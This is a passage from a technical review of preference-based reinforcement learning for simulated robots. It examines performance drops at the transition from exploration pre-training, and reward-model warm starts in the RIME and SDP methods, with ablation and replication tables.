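Training the critic beforehand helps only if its values are accurate. In *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jelley, Devlin and colleagues (2024) used fixed datasets that include the true reward. They first trained the policy to imitate the actions in the data and the critic to predict the returns that followed, then switched to ordinary actor-critic training. When they pre-trained only the policy, performance quickly deteriorated, which they attribute to the randomly initialized critic. Pre-training both often more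 than halved the total training time, but performance still dropped in some cases.

Jelley and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in the policy's objective at the switch, an explanation that also applies to PEBBLE. The policy is first trained to copy the actions in the data, then to choose the action with the highest predicted value, which draws it toward any action the critic overrates. They saw this problem more on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which have six-dimensional actions and noisier observed returns, than on Hopper, which has three-dimensional actions. On robot-hand tasks with only 25 human demonstrations, performance often collapsed soon after pre-training. PEBBLE's policy makes a similar change, from maximizing novelty to maximizing predicted reward, with a critic that has had no pre-training for the new objective.

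Their analysis also indicates how long an initial error can last. In an idealised form of value learning, each full round of refitting multiplies the remaining initial error by the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, an initial error of 50 is still about 18 after 100 rounds and takes about 390 rounds to fall below 1.

A policy and critic can fail when the data change, even if both were trained on the true reward. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) pre-trained agents on stored data, then discarded the data and continued training on new experience. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of two standard algorithms, CQL and IQL, fell to nearly 0% and did not recover. The success rate of a third, CalQL, also fell but later returned to roughly its earlier level.

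Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a downward spiral. CQL and CalQL avoid overestimation by assigning low values to actions outside the stored data. Once online training begins, the agent encounters such actions, and their low values enter the training targets for the new data. The estimates fall further, and by the time they recover, the policy has lost its skill. IQL's values also fell at the switch, although it works differently. Keeping some of the old data in each training batch reduced the problem. With less old data, the critic's values on that data diverged more, although it still fit the new data well.

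PEBBLE should be less prone to this spiral because it keeps its replay buffer and SAC does not deliberately lower the values of unfamiliar actions. In both cases, though, the policy learns from the critic while the critic's values are still changing sharply.

To address this, Zhou and colleagues first run the pre-trained policy for 5,000 steps without updating it, to collect data that match its own behaviour. They then resume training with SAC. Performance still dips at the start but recovers quickly, and without those 5,000 steps the results were worse or much more variable. On a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into a frame, success rose from 13 out of 20 attempts to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, 11 of which were spent collecting the initial data.

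Later work reports similar drops and only partial remedies. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025) found an initial drop on tasks where the pre-trained policy was weak, and attributes it to the policy and critic changing at the same time, each making the other's learning less stable. Penalising departures from the pre-trained behaviour removed the drop, but could limit final performance because the agent explored less. Updating the critic more often per step reduced the drop without removing it, and required more computation. In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), returns on Ant and Walker2D fell below the expert's level during the first 200,000 steps. Pre-training the critic did not help on the humanoid tasks, which have far more inputs than the others.

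Whether an agent should keep its pre-trained networks depends on how they were trained. Uchendu and colleagues compared keeping them with starting over in simulated mazes. In both versions, a fixed pre-trained policy controlled the first part of each episode, then a second policy took over. The second policy and its critic started either as copies of the pre-trained networks or from random parameters. The scores below are averages over 20 runs.

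| Maze | Stored transitions for pre-training | Copied networks | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 100,000 | 22.2 | 86.9 |
| Medium | 1 million | 92.2 | 91.1 |
| Large | 100,000 | 0.5 | 36.3 |
| Large | 1 million | 72.2 | 62.9 |

The copied networks did far worse than randomly initialized ones when there was little data, but with ten times as much data they did about as well in the medium maze and somewhat better in the large one. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that starting from the pre-trained critic sped up learning in mazes, where the stored data covered a wide range of states, but brought no additional benefit in some other domains. The pre-trained policy was crucial on the kitchen tasks.

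These results help explain PEBBLE's reset. Its pre-training data are varied but limited, and its critic has learned values for a different reward, so discarding that critic may be sensible. The risk comes from letting the policy learn from the new critic immediately.

Evidence from real robots supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In *Robo-ValueRL*, Xia, Ren and colleagues (2026) used 240 hours of demonstrations and more than 3,000 attempts by the robot itself. They measured whether their value estimates rose as a task progressed and distinguished good actions from bad ones. Policies did better when the estimates were more reliable. To avoid losing the pre-trained skill, they froze the policy and trained a small network to add limited corrections to its actions. The complete system succeeded in 86% of attempts at inserting a chip and 84% at taking blocks apart. However, the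 link between reliable value estimates and success is an association, and these estimates differ from PEBBLE's critic because they estimate task progress from camera images.

### Measuring the drop

A drop can be deep but brief, or shallow but long, so a single number doesn't describe it well. Let $J(t)$ be the true return after $t$ environment steps, $t_0$ the step at which the online phase begins, and $J_0=J(t_0)$ the return at that point. Three measures together describe the gap:

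- Depth is the largest fall below the starting return, $J_0-\min_t J(t)$, taken over the period before the agent recovers.
- Time to recover, $T$, is the number of steps from $t_0$ until the return is back at $J_0$.
- Area lost adds up the shortfall over that time. With episodes of $H$ steps, it is

$$A=\frac{1}{H}\int_{t_0}^{t_0+T}\max\big(0,\;J_0-J(t)\big)\,dt$$

Suppose a walker's return falls steadily from 200 to 50, then climbs steadily back to 200, all within 40,000 steps. The depth is 150, and the average shortfall is 75 over 40 episodes, so the area lost is 3,000 points. Another run falls to 20 but recovers within 5,000 steps. Its depth is 180, but it loses only 450 points.

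Zhou and colleagues similarly distinguish "unlearning", a drop at the start of fine-tuning from which the agent may recover, from "forgetting", damage so severe that recovery becomes nearly impossible. An agent that has forgotten has no finite $T$, and its lost area keeps growing until training stops.

Noise can easily distort these measures. If an unchanged policy's return varies between test episodes with a standard deviation of 50, the lowest of ten single-episode tests will typically be about 77 points below the average, which would look like a drop. Averaging several episodes in each test reduces this problem. The tests also have to be frequent, since tests 10,000 steps apart can entirely miss a dip that lasts 5,000 steps.

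Averaging the learning curves of several runs creates a different distortion. If the runs reach their lowest points at different times, the average curve shows a shallower and longer dip than any single run does. It is better to compute the measures for each run and then average them.

A reference run is also useful, in which an agent goes through the same pre-training and critic reset but then learns from the true reward. If its return fell just as far, the labels could not be the main cause of the drop. The difference between the two runs would be a better estimate of the harm from the early reward model than the drop alone.

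### What an exploring policy has to lose

In most of the experiments with known rewards, the agent started with a policy that was already good at its task. PEBBLE's policy has only learned to reach unfamiliar states, so it seems to have no task skill to lose. The true return on Walker Walk can't go below zero, so if it is low at the switch, it can't drop much. Losing some of the pretrained behavior may even be necessary, because the agent has to give up much of its exploration to walk.

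Pre-training is still useful when the return is low, because the teacher needs varied clips to compare. If the first reward model overrates one posture and the policy settles into it, the new clips all look alike and the next batch of comparisons provides little information. The program can still send the teacher older clips from the replay buffer, but they show only what the agent did before the switch.

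The true return is a poor measure of this loss. A walker that lies still and one that tries many movements on the ground could earn similar returns, but the second produces far more useful behaviour for comparisons. One could measure the variety directly by averaging PEBBLE's exploration reward over recent episodes before and after the switch, using the same number of states each time. Each fall of 0.69 in the average would mean that the typical distance between neighbouring states had halved.

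The agent also loses a usable critic. A critic trained on the exploration reward has the wrong values for the task, but its network may have learned useful features of the robot's movement. *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives some reason to expect this. Agents trained on stored data without the task reward adapted to the real task as well as, or better than, agents trained with that reward by specialised methods. The paper suggests that learning without a specific task produces better features. *Pretraining in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, also reports that agents trained on exploration rewards can adapt quickly once they have a task.

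A less specialised policy can also help when the task changes. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies trained to be more or less cautious about actions with uncertain results. The most cautious policy did best when the task stayed the same, but the least cautious did best when the rewards and physics changed. Switching from an exploration reward to a learned reward always changes the task, so broad behaviour could be worth preserving at that point.

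It is less certain how much pre-training helps. In *URLB* (2021), a benchmark for agents that explore without a task, many methods performed worse after fine-tuning when pre-training was longer. Those agents explored for up to 2 million steps, compared with roughly 10,000 in PEBBLE, so the result may not apply there. Still, it means we can't simply assume that an agent's pre-training is valuable and that the switch destroys that value.

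Supplying reward knowledge before fine-tuning is one way to measure how much its absence hurts performance. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) compares agents that began fine-tuning with no knowledge of the reward to agents that had fitted a reward predictor to the true reward while exploring, without letting it influence the exploration. The same comparison in preference-based learning would leave the pre-trained policy and the critic reset unchanged, and vary only the reward model's accuracy at the transition.

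## Warm-starting the reward model on exploration rewards

During pre-training, the program already computes an exploration reward for every state the agent visits. RIME also trains the reward model to predict that reward. By the first query session, the reward model assigns high values to unfamiliar states and low values to familiar ones, whereas PEBBLE's reward model would still assign arbitrary values.

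### The method, step by step

The exploration reward is the logarithm of a distance, so it can take any value, while the reward model's output layer only produces values between −1 and 1. Cheng and colleagues therefore subtract the mean $\bar r$ of the exploration rewards, divide by three standard deviations $\sigma_r$, and clip the result:

$$r^{\text{int}}_{\text{norm}}(s)=\text{clip}\left(\frac{r^{\text{int}}(s)-\bar r}{3\sigma_r},\;-1+\eta,\;1-\eta\right)$$

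With a raw value of 1.2, a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the normalised reward is $0.6/1.2=0.5$. A raw value of 2.0 would give 1.17, which the program clips to just under 1. The margin $\eta$ ($10^{-8}$) keeps the target below 1 because the output layer can approach 1 but never produce it.

The reward model then learns these values by squared error:

$$L=\mathbb E\left[\tfrac12\big(\hat r(s,a)-r^{\text{int}}_{\text{norm}}(s)\big)^2\right]$$

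This is ordinary regression with a separate target for each state, so there is no need to divide credit among the 50 steps of a segment. The target doesn't depend on the action, so the warm-started model learns to give every action in a state the same reward. Any differences between actions have to come from the teacher's labels.

The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the program stores each transition with its normalised exploration reward.
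2. SAC updates the policy and critic on random batches of these transitions. At each of these updates, the reward model also takes a training step on the squared error.
3. After 9,000 steps (2,000 on Cheetah Run), pre-training ends. The program keeps the policy, the critic and the reward model.
4. At the first query session the reward model switches to the usual cross-entropy loss on comparisons. The program relabels the replay buffer, and the online phase continues as in PEBBLE.

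The critic and reward model match only approximately at the switch. The critic learns from exploration rewards computed when the agent visited each state, while the reward model's target for a state is based on a comparison with all the states the agent has visited so far.

### Why a target without task information might help

Fitting the reward model to exploration rewards doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the true reward, so the bound on the critic's error gives no reason to expect an improvement.

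The warm start is meant to keep rewards consistent when online learning begins. At the end of pre-training, the critic estimates sums of future exploration rewards. If the reward model predicts those same rewards, the critic's estimates are still roughly right when the reward model takes over. Suppose a stored transition has an exploration reward of 0.5. A reward model with random parameters might predict 0.02 for it, so the reward would change by 0.48 even if the teacher's labels had no effect. A warm-started model predicts about 0.5, and that prediction then changes only through training on the labels.

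They may move it a long way, though. The program relabels the buffer only after the reward model has trained on the first batch. If the teacher's preferences have nothing to do with novelty, the warm-started model will get about half of that batch wrong, often with high confidence. The normalised rewards have a standard deviation of about a third, so two segments could easily differ by 0.1 per step. Over 50 steps that adds up to 5, which gives a predicted probability of 99.3% that the teacher prefers the more unusual segment. Every label that contradicts such a prediction produces a large gradient.

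How smooth the transition is therefore depends on how much the reward model trains on its first labels. If it trains only a little, the agent mostly continues to seek novelty, which at least keeps its clips varied for the second query session. Training it a lot again gives the critic rewards it hasn't learned.

Another possibility is that novelty correlates with the true reward on some tasks. A walker that has spent nine episodes falling is rarely upright, so upright postures probably lie far from their neighbours and earn high exploration rewards. The true reward also favours them. On Button Press, moving the arm to an unusual corner away from the button is just as novel but doesn't help press it. Cheng and colleagues don't report this correlation, although they could compute it from the pre-training buffer and the true reward.

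### Why RIME's label filter needs a good first model

The other half of RIME is a filter for wrong labels, and Cheng and colleagues introduce the warm start partly for its sake. The filter looks at the loss on each label, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to that answer. It keeps labels whose loss is below a threshold:

$$\tau=-\ln\rho+\alpha\rho+\beta s$$

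Here $\rho$ is the largest loss among the labels used in the previous update, $\alpha$ is 0.5, $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses, and $\beta$ is a weight that falls from 3 to 1 during training.

The first two terms come from a short argument. If the loss on correct labels never exceeds $\rho$, the model gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. The wrong answer then has a probability of at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, so its loss is at least

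$$-\ln\big(1-e^{-\rho}\big)\approx-\ln\rho+\frac{\rho}{2}$$

With $\rho=0.1$, every wrong label has a loss of at least 2.35 and is easy to tell from a correct one. But a model that gives every answer a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 on both correct and wrong labels, so no threshold can separate them. A randomly initialised reward model starts out close to 50% on every answer.

Early mistakes also persist. On Walker Walk the threshold ends at 0.97, so the filter drops any label to which the model gives a probability below 38%. On Button Press it ends at 0.71, which corresponds to 49%. By then the reward model trains almost entirely on labels that match its own predictions, and if those are wrong, the filter removes the accurate labels that could have corrected them.

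Cheng and colleagues argue that a warm-started model gives the filter a better start because it contains more information than a random one. It's unclear why information about novelty would help. The filter also flips a label when its loss exceeds $3\ln 10$, or 6.9, which means the model assigned that label a probability below one in a thousand. A difference in predicted reward of only 0.14 per step between two segments is enough to reach this threshold, so a confident prediction based on novelty could cause the filter to reverse a correct label.

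RIME has some protection against this. It sets $\rho$ to infinity at the start, so the threshold rejects nothing in the first update, and the large initial $\beta$ keeps the threshold loose for a while after that. This looseness seems to matter a lot. When Cheng and colleagues tried five fixed thresholds on Walker Walk with 30% errors, returns ranged from 98 to 468, and the strictest threshold did worst. Four of the five did worse than PEBBLE without a filter (431), while the adaptive threshold reached 741.

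### What the ablation found

Cheng and colleagues removed RIME's components in turn on two tasks, with five runs per version. The figures below give final performance and its standard deviation, measured as true return on Walker Walk and as the percentage of successful attempts on Button Press. "Threshold" is the part of the filter that drops labels, and "flipping" is the part that reverses them.

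| Version | Walker, 10% errors | Walker, 30% errors | Button Press, 10% errors | Button Press, 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No components | 749 ± 123 | 431 ± 157 | 93.1 ± 10.6 | 22.0 ± 13.8 |
| Warm start only | 821 ± 93 | 483 ± 144 | 92.7 ± 11.8 | 25.8 ± 16.2 |
| Threshold and flipping | 688 ± 148 | 457 ± 190 | 97.2 ± 4.6 | 64.7 ± 26.5 |
| Warm start and flipping | 886 ± 70 | 492 ± 188 | 89.8 ± 11.5 | 35.1 ± 24.1 |
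| Warm start and threshold | 842 ± 107 | 693 ± 167 | 96.9 ± 4.0 | 51.4 ± 30.0 |
| Full RIME | 909 ± 132 | 741 ± 139 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 80.0 ± 27.7 |

The warm start by itself added only 72 and 52 points on Walker Walk, less than the spread between runs of the same version, and had almost no effect on Button Press.

Adding it to the full filter made a much larger difference on Walker Walk, where scores rose by 221 points at 10% errors and 284 at 30%. Both gains exceed the standard deviations of the two versions compared and amount to about 2.5 and 2.7 standard errors. This is decent evidence of an effect, but it isn't conclusive, because each version had only five runs and there were eight comparisons to choose from. On Button Press the gains were 2.7 and 15.3 percentage points, both within the spread across runs.

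On Walker Walk, the two components evidently depend on each other. With 30% label errors, the warm start alone added 52 points and the filter alone added 26, but together they added 310. With 10% errors, the filter without a warm start averaged less than PEBBLE. This is roughly what we would expect if a random reward model made the filter discard the wrong labels early on. A system without such a filter may not benefit as much from a warm start.

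Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the number of labels. At a 10% error rate, Walker Walk had 500 labels and Button Press had 10,000. At 30%, they had 1,000 and 20,000. The first batch was the same size on both tasks (50 or 100 labels), but Button Press had a query session every 5,000 steps and Walker Walk only every 20,000, so a poor first model had less time to harm training on Button Press. The explanation is plausible, but the tasks differ in other ways too, perhaps including how well novelty matches the true reward. A proper test would vary the number of labels on a single task.

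Delaying the filter might work as well as improving the first model. Cheng and colleagues tested adaptive denoising training, which drops the labels with the highest losses, gradually raising the share dropped from zero to 30%. With 30% errors and no warm start, PEBBLE with this method reached 572 ± 247 on Walker Walk and 74.1% ± 20.9 on Button Press, compared with 457 and 64.7% for RIME's own filter. The differences are within the spreads, so this is weak evidence.

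The results at least show that training on comparisons can still improve a reward model first fitted by squared error, whereas the one in *Residual Reward Models* almost stopped learning when the loss changed.

### The transition itself, and the critic

The ablation only includes scores from the end of training, so we can't tell from it whether the warm start closed the transition gap. A run could avoid the initial drop and finish no better, or drop just as far and finish higher because the filter kept more correct labels. The plot of the gap only goes up to a return of about 200, so a brief dip there can hardly account directly for a difference of 284 points at the end of training.

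The "warm start only" version may differ from PEBBLE in its critic as well as its warm start. RIME keeps its critic, while PEBBLE resets its own, and the version with no components has exactly the scores that Cheng and colleagues report for PEBBLE. The paper doesn't say whether the versions without a warm start kept or reset the critic.

The plot of the transition separates the effects of the two changes better than the ablation does, because one of its curves shows PEBBLE with the critic kept and no warm start. Cheng and colleagues write that resetting the critic makes the drop worse. The warm-started version also dropped less, so both changes appear to help, but the paper does not quantify either effect.

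Experiments with known rewards give conflicting results on how much pre-training the critic helps. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) compared a pre-trained critic with a random one on six tasks, starting from the same pre-trained policy. The pre-trained critic brought little or no improvement and slowed learning on several tasks. Any early advantage later disappeared. In contrast, *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a critic given an extra phase of training just before fine-tuning consistently beat a random one. The choice of data for that phase mattered, since a critic trained only on newly collected data did worse than one trained with the full method.

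RIME's critic has learned to assign high value to novelty, which is further from the task than what either of those critics had learned. RIME's critic seems useful only while the predicted rewards stay close to the exploration rewards.

Some of the benefit might come from the normalisation. In *Unsupervised-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, agents learned skills from stored data with a reward unrelated to the task, then switched to the true reward and carried over both policy and critic. Matching the scales of the two rewards prevented a drop in performance at the start of online training. It also led to much better final performance on tasks with frequent rewards, such as Walker Run and Cheetah Run, although each result comes from only four runs. RIME similarly rescales the exploration reward into the range of the reward model's output. A good control would be PEBBLE with normalised exploration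 rewards, a carried-over critic and a random reward model. If its performance dropped no more than RIME's at the transition, fitting the reward model to novelty would be unnecessary.

### Tests of the complete system

The remaining results in the RIME paper come from the warm start and the filter together. Averaged over five error rates and ten runs each, RIME's return on Walker Walk was 838, compared with 692 for PEBBLE. On Quadruped Walk, the returns were 416 for RIME and 209 for PEBBLE. RIME also did better on all three robot-arm tasks, including Sweep Into, where it succeeded in 52% of attempts and PEBBLE in 19%. RIME didn't improve on PEBBLE on Cheetah Run, where its return was 602 and PEBBLE's was 605. Cheetah Run also had the shortest warm start, with only 2,000 steps of pre-training, but Cheng and colleagues didn't test whether a longer one would have helped.

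When the teacher makes no mistakes, the filter has no wrong labels to remove, so any gain is more likely to come from the warm start or the kept critic. On Walker Walk, RIME reached 959 ± 3 over five runs and PEBBLE 877 ± 44. The gap is larger than either spread, and RIME's runs varied far less. On Quadruped Walk the means were closer (678 ± 33 and 620 ± 194), and on Button Press both methods always succeeded. On Hammer, RIME succeeded in 56% of attempts and PEBBLE in 37%, but with standard deviations of 27 and 45 points the difference means little. MRN, which has no warm start, succeeded in 67%. The Walker result is the most encouraging sign that the warm start can help without wrong labels. However, the filter can still change training by dropping correct labels that disagree strongly with the reward model's predictions, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test the warm start alone with this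 teacher.

In the test with people, five students taught the one-legged Hopper to do backflips. Each student gave 100 labels per algorithm, ten at a time. For each student, the experimenters ran RIME and PEBBLE side by side and shuffled their clips together, so the student couldn't tell which algorithm a pair came from. The labelling took about five minutes, or 20 including waiting. RIME clearly outperformed PEBBLE and learned to do several backflips in a row.

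That success is rather surprising, given the students' error rate of nearly 40%. If the errors were random, each label would convey at most 0.03 bits, so 100 labels would convey about 3 bits at most, hardly enough to specify a backflip. RIME's return on Walker Walk was only 498 after 1,000 labels from a scripted teacher with 40% random errors. The students' disagreements were probably mostly on pairs of similar clips, or reflected a different but consistent idea of a good backflip.

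A later experiment with a machine teacher supports the first of these explanations. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a small vision-language model (a network that takes images and text) answered 46% of comparisons wrongly on CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole. The agent still learned, with a return of −201. When the experimenters instead flipped the same share of labels at random, the return was −2,237. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of nearly identical images, where a wrong answer does little harm.

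The human test is weak evidence for the warm start because it involved one task, five labellers and the full system. Random flips may also be a poor model of the errors people make.

### Replications and later use

The most useful independent check is a re-run of RIME in the same 2026 paper. It included the pre-training of the reward model and used the same batch sizes, with five runs per condition. It used 1,000 labels on Walker Walk and 4,000 on Quadruped Walk throughout. Cheng and colleagues used half as many at a 10% error rate, so the re-run had an advantage at that error rate.

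| Task | Random errors | Original RIME result | 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 10% | 909 ± 132 | 848 ± 99 |
| Walker Walk | 20% | 894 ± 80 | 633 ± 153 |
| Walker Walk | 30% | 741 ± 139 | 363 ± 177 |
| Walker Walk | 40% | 498 | 120 ± 104 |
| Quadruped Walk | 10% | 484 ± 166 | 575 ± 270 |
| Quadruped Walk | 20% | 477 ± 152 | 328 ± 168 |
| Quadruped Walk | 30% | 301 ± 184 | 313 ± 194 |

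The Quadruped results agree within their wide spreads. On Walker Walk, the two sets of results diverge as the error rate rises. At 30%, the re-run's average is about half the original and below the 431 that Cheng and colleagues reported for plain PEBBLE. The ablation found the warm start's largest benefit, 284 points, in this same setting. That gain should be treated with caution until someone explains the discrepancy, which could come from a difference in code, settings or evaluation.

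The re-run also compared RIME with PEBBLE and two other methods, under random errors and several kinds of systematic error. RIME came first in 6% of cases on Cheetah Run, 37% on Walker Walk and 44% on Quadruped Walk. If all four methods were equally good, each would come first in 25% of cases, so RIME beat that baseline on Walker Walk and Quadruped Walk. RIME also showed no advantage on Cheetah Run in the original paper.

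To test the filter's dependence on its own model, the experimenters flipped 30% of the labels, choosing pairs where the wrong answer was closest to the reward model's prediction and would therefore pass the filter. Compared with random flips, this lowered the return on Quadruped Walk from 313 to 85 but raised it on Walker Walk from 363 to 550, so wrong labels that pass the filter don't always do more damage.

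Other recent work has drawn on RIME's filter more than on its warm start. *PrefMoE* (2026) fits reward models to a fixed set of 2,000 comparisons and includes a version of RIME as a baseline. It describes that baseline as using the filter and a learning rate that rises gradually from zero, but doesn't mention fitting to exploration rewards. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) drops exploration from pre-training and starts the policy from one to three expert demonstrations. It trains three reward models at once, each on low-loss labels selected by another. With 40% of labels wrong, TREND's success rates were nearly 40 percentage points higher on Button Press and 70 higher on Hammer than those of baselines with the same demonstrations. RIME was among the methods compared, but TREND changes both the policy's starting point and the filter, so its higher success rates are weak evidence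 about the warm start.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) returns to PEBBLE's exploration phase, which leaves the reward model untrained. The paper keeps this phase because its experiments run in simulation, where undesirable exploratory movements do no damage. On a physical robot, an agent whose reward model has learned to reward novelty could keep making such movements after the switch, until training on the labels corrected the reward model.

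## Warm-starting on unlabelled data assumed to be poor

RIME gives the reward model a different target for each state. A simpler warm start uses one target for all states, so that the model predicts the same reward everywhere the agent has been. The model learns nothing about which states are better, but this training removes the arbitrary ranking that its random initial parameters gave the visited states.

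### What an untrained reward model already prefers

Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, examined reward models before they had received any labels. They used two gridworlds, 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 cells, in which the agent starts in the top left corner and the true reward is minus the distance to the goal in the bottom right corner. With the usual ways of initialising parameters at random, the predicted reward peaked in some cells and was lower around them, and three random seeds gave quite different predictions. The agent later did significantly better when the initial predictions happened to favour the goal than when they favoured other cells.

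These initial preferences are weak, and a single label can outweigh them in the states it covers. PEBBLE also trains the reward model on a first batch of labels before the agent follows it. But the random initial preferences can persist where those labels contain little information. Even small differences in reward can steer the policy there, because only SAC's entropy bonus otherwise distinguishes the actions.

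The remedy is to fit the reward model, once, to the same constant $\epsilon$ for every state that the agent visited during pre-training:

$$L=\sum_{\text{visited } s}\big\lVert \hat r(s)-\epsilon\big\rVert$$

This warm start needs no labels and very little computation. Verma and Kambhampati set $\epsilon$ to 0.4 and collected the states in 15 episodes of exploration. They then ran PEBBLE, replacing SAC with a simpler learning algorithm because the gridworld has only four actions. On the small grid, the warm-started agents got higher returns than agents with other initialisations, and their returns varied less between runs. On the large grid, they outperformed the one alternative tested. The reward model's predictions there were not completely uniform, but they were more consistent in unvisited cells far from the start.

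This is weak evidence about robots. The curves for the small grid average three runs per method, which is very few for a claim about variance, and the paper does not test a larger task. Its explanation of how the random map affects the agent is plausible but based on only a handful of examples.

### Sub-optimal Data Pre-training, step by step

Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at a similar procedure from a different starting point. Bad behaviour is the easiest kind to collect, and its true reward is usually close to the minimum. Their method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), therefore labels all of it with the minimum reward, which they take to be zero:

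1. A random policy acts for 50,000 steps, and the program stores the transitions. On Walker Walk that is 50 episodes.
2. The program labels every transition with a reward of 0.
3. The reward model trains on these labels by squared error, as RIME's does on exploration rewards.
4. The same transitions, with their zero rewards, go into the agent's replay buffer.
5. The agent acts for a while, and its policy and critic update from the buffer. The pre-trained reward model supplies the rewards for the new transitions.
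6. The first query session begins, and training continues as in the base algorithm.

The fifth step lasts as long as the interval between query sessions, which is 20,000 steps on the locomotion tasks and 5,000 or 10,000 on the robot-arm tasks. Without this step, the teacher could only compare segments of random behaviour, all of which the reward model already treats as poor. The teacher's segments therefore come from a separate pool, which is empty until the fifth step and receives only new behaviour. On Door Open, a robot-arm task, Muslimani and Taylor plotted the states before and after the fifth step and found that their distribution had changed.

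It's less clear what the agent learns during that step. Almost all its rewards are near zero, so the critic has little to learn from. The policy could change mainly because of SAC's entropy bonus, or because the reward model happens to predict higher rewards in unfamiliar states. Either would produce new clips, but not necessarily better ones.

SDP keeps PEBBLE's exploration phase, which lasts 9,000 steps in the listed settings. In most experiments, SDP also labelled those steps with a reward of zero. The exceptions include Walker Walk and Quadruped Walk, where even random behaviour sometimes earns a noticeable reward.

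### Results with a scripted teacher

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four algorithms (PEBBLE, SURF, MRN and RUNE) and tested them on nine tasks, with five runs per version. RUNE rewards the agent for visiting states on which its reward networks disagree. Most of the label budgets were small. Walker Walk, for example, had 100 labels, compared with 500 or 1,000 in the RIME experiments.

The table gives the final return or success rate for PEBBLE with and without SDP. It also gives how many of four algorithms SDP significantly improved, either in final performance or in learning speed, measured by the area under the learning curve.

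| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP | Algorithms improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 48 | 226 ± 136 | 534 ± 58 | 4 |
| Walker Walk | 100 | 174 ± 100 | 490 ± 50 | 4 |
| Cheetah Run | 200 | 583 ± 68 | 705 ± 102 | 1 |
| Quadruped Walk | 500 | 350 ± 229 | 753 ± 105 | 3 |
| Hammer | 7,500 | 10% ± 14 | 66% ± 21 | 4 |
| Door Unlock | 500 | 42% ± 34 | 80% ± 16 | 2 |
| Door Lock | 500 | 38% ± 30 | 80% ± 8 | 1 |
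| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 4% ± 7 | 36% ± 25 | 3 |
| Window Open | 200 | 34% ± 37 | 54% ± 26 | 1 |

SDP produced significant gains in 23 of 36 comparisons. It lowered the average in a few of the others, such as RUNE on Door Lock (from 62% to 40%), but none of these drops was significant.

The reported statistics slightly overstate the evidence. The ± figures are 95% intervals, apparently calculated with a large-sample formula, and the correct intervals for five runs would be about 1.6 times as wide. The p-values match one-sided tests, which can detect an improvement but not harm. Doubling them for two-sided tests leaves 20 significant gains and still no significant harm. On Door Unlock, the appendix marks RUNE's rise from 26% to 36% as significant but not SURF's rise from 20% to 80%, so those two p-values are probably in the wrong rows. None of this changes the overall result, because if SDP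 had no effect, chance would produce only two to four significant gains in 36 comparisons with two measures each.

A more serious doubt is that some of SDP's gain could come from better queries instead of a better reward model. To make the comparison fair, Muslimani and Taylor gave the baselines the same 50,000 random transitions as SDP, for use by both the reward model and the agent. If those transitions joined the pool of segments for the teacher, they made up about 85% of it when PEBBLE's 9,000 exploration steps ended. On the locomotion tasks the program chose segments uniformly at random, so PEBBLE would have used most of its first labels on random behaviour, while SDP used all of its labels on newer behaviour. Running PEBBLE without the random data would show how much this affected the results.

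Tuning may also have given SDP a small advantage. Muslimani and Taylor tried two output layers for the reward model and kept the one with the better final performance. In the listed settings, PEBBLE uses the same layer on every task, but SDP uses a different one on three tasks.

### Numerical ratings

In another set of experiments, the teacher rated one segment at a time, giving the sum of its true rewards. The base algorithm was a variant of PEBBLE that trains the reward model on these ratings with a squared-error loss.

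| Task | Ratings | PEBBLE variant | With SDP | SAC on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 100 | 363 ± 181 | 931 ± 37 | 961 ± 6 |
| Cheetah Run | 60 | 522 ± 239 | 863 ± 49 | 794 ± 44 |
| Quadruped Walk | 200 | 544 ± 193 | 777 ± 157 | 913 ± 34 |

With 60 to 200 ratings, SDP performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On Walker Walk, it gained 568 points from 100 ratings and 316 from 100 comparisons.

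The zero label fits ratings better than it fits comparisons. A rating fixes the level of the reward as well as the ranking, so a label of zero on a twitching walker is one more rating, and roughly correct. SDP in effect adds 50,000 automatic ratings to 100 collected as feedback, and the reward model uses the same loss for both. Comparisons don't fix the level, so labelling every random transition zero adds no more information than labelling them all 0.4. The two sets of experiments also differ in how much information the feedback contains. An exact sum of rewards contains far more than a choice between two clips, but people can't give such sums.

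### Data from other tasks

A team may have poor data from an earlier task with the same robot. Muslimani and Taylor tested this case by using data from Walker Stand to learn Walker Walk, from Quadruped Walk to learn Quadruped Run, and from Drawer Open to learn Door Open. They collected the data with partly trained policies, which scored about 15–20% of what a fully trained policy achieves on the earlier task. They didn't use a random policy because it moves the robot in the same way whatever the task, so its data would have been the same as usual.

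In all three cases, SDP did about as well with the borrowed data as with random data from the target task. This is encouraging because the borrowed data were less clearly bad than random data. A walker that has begun to learn to stand has made some progress towards walking, yet SDP gives those steps a reward of zero. However, the test covers only three pairs of closely related tasks and one base algorithm, PEBBLE.

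### The study with people

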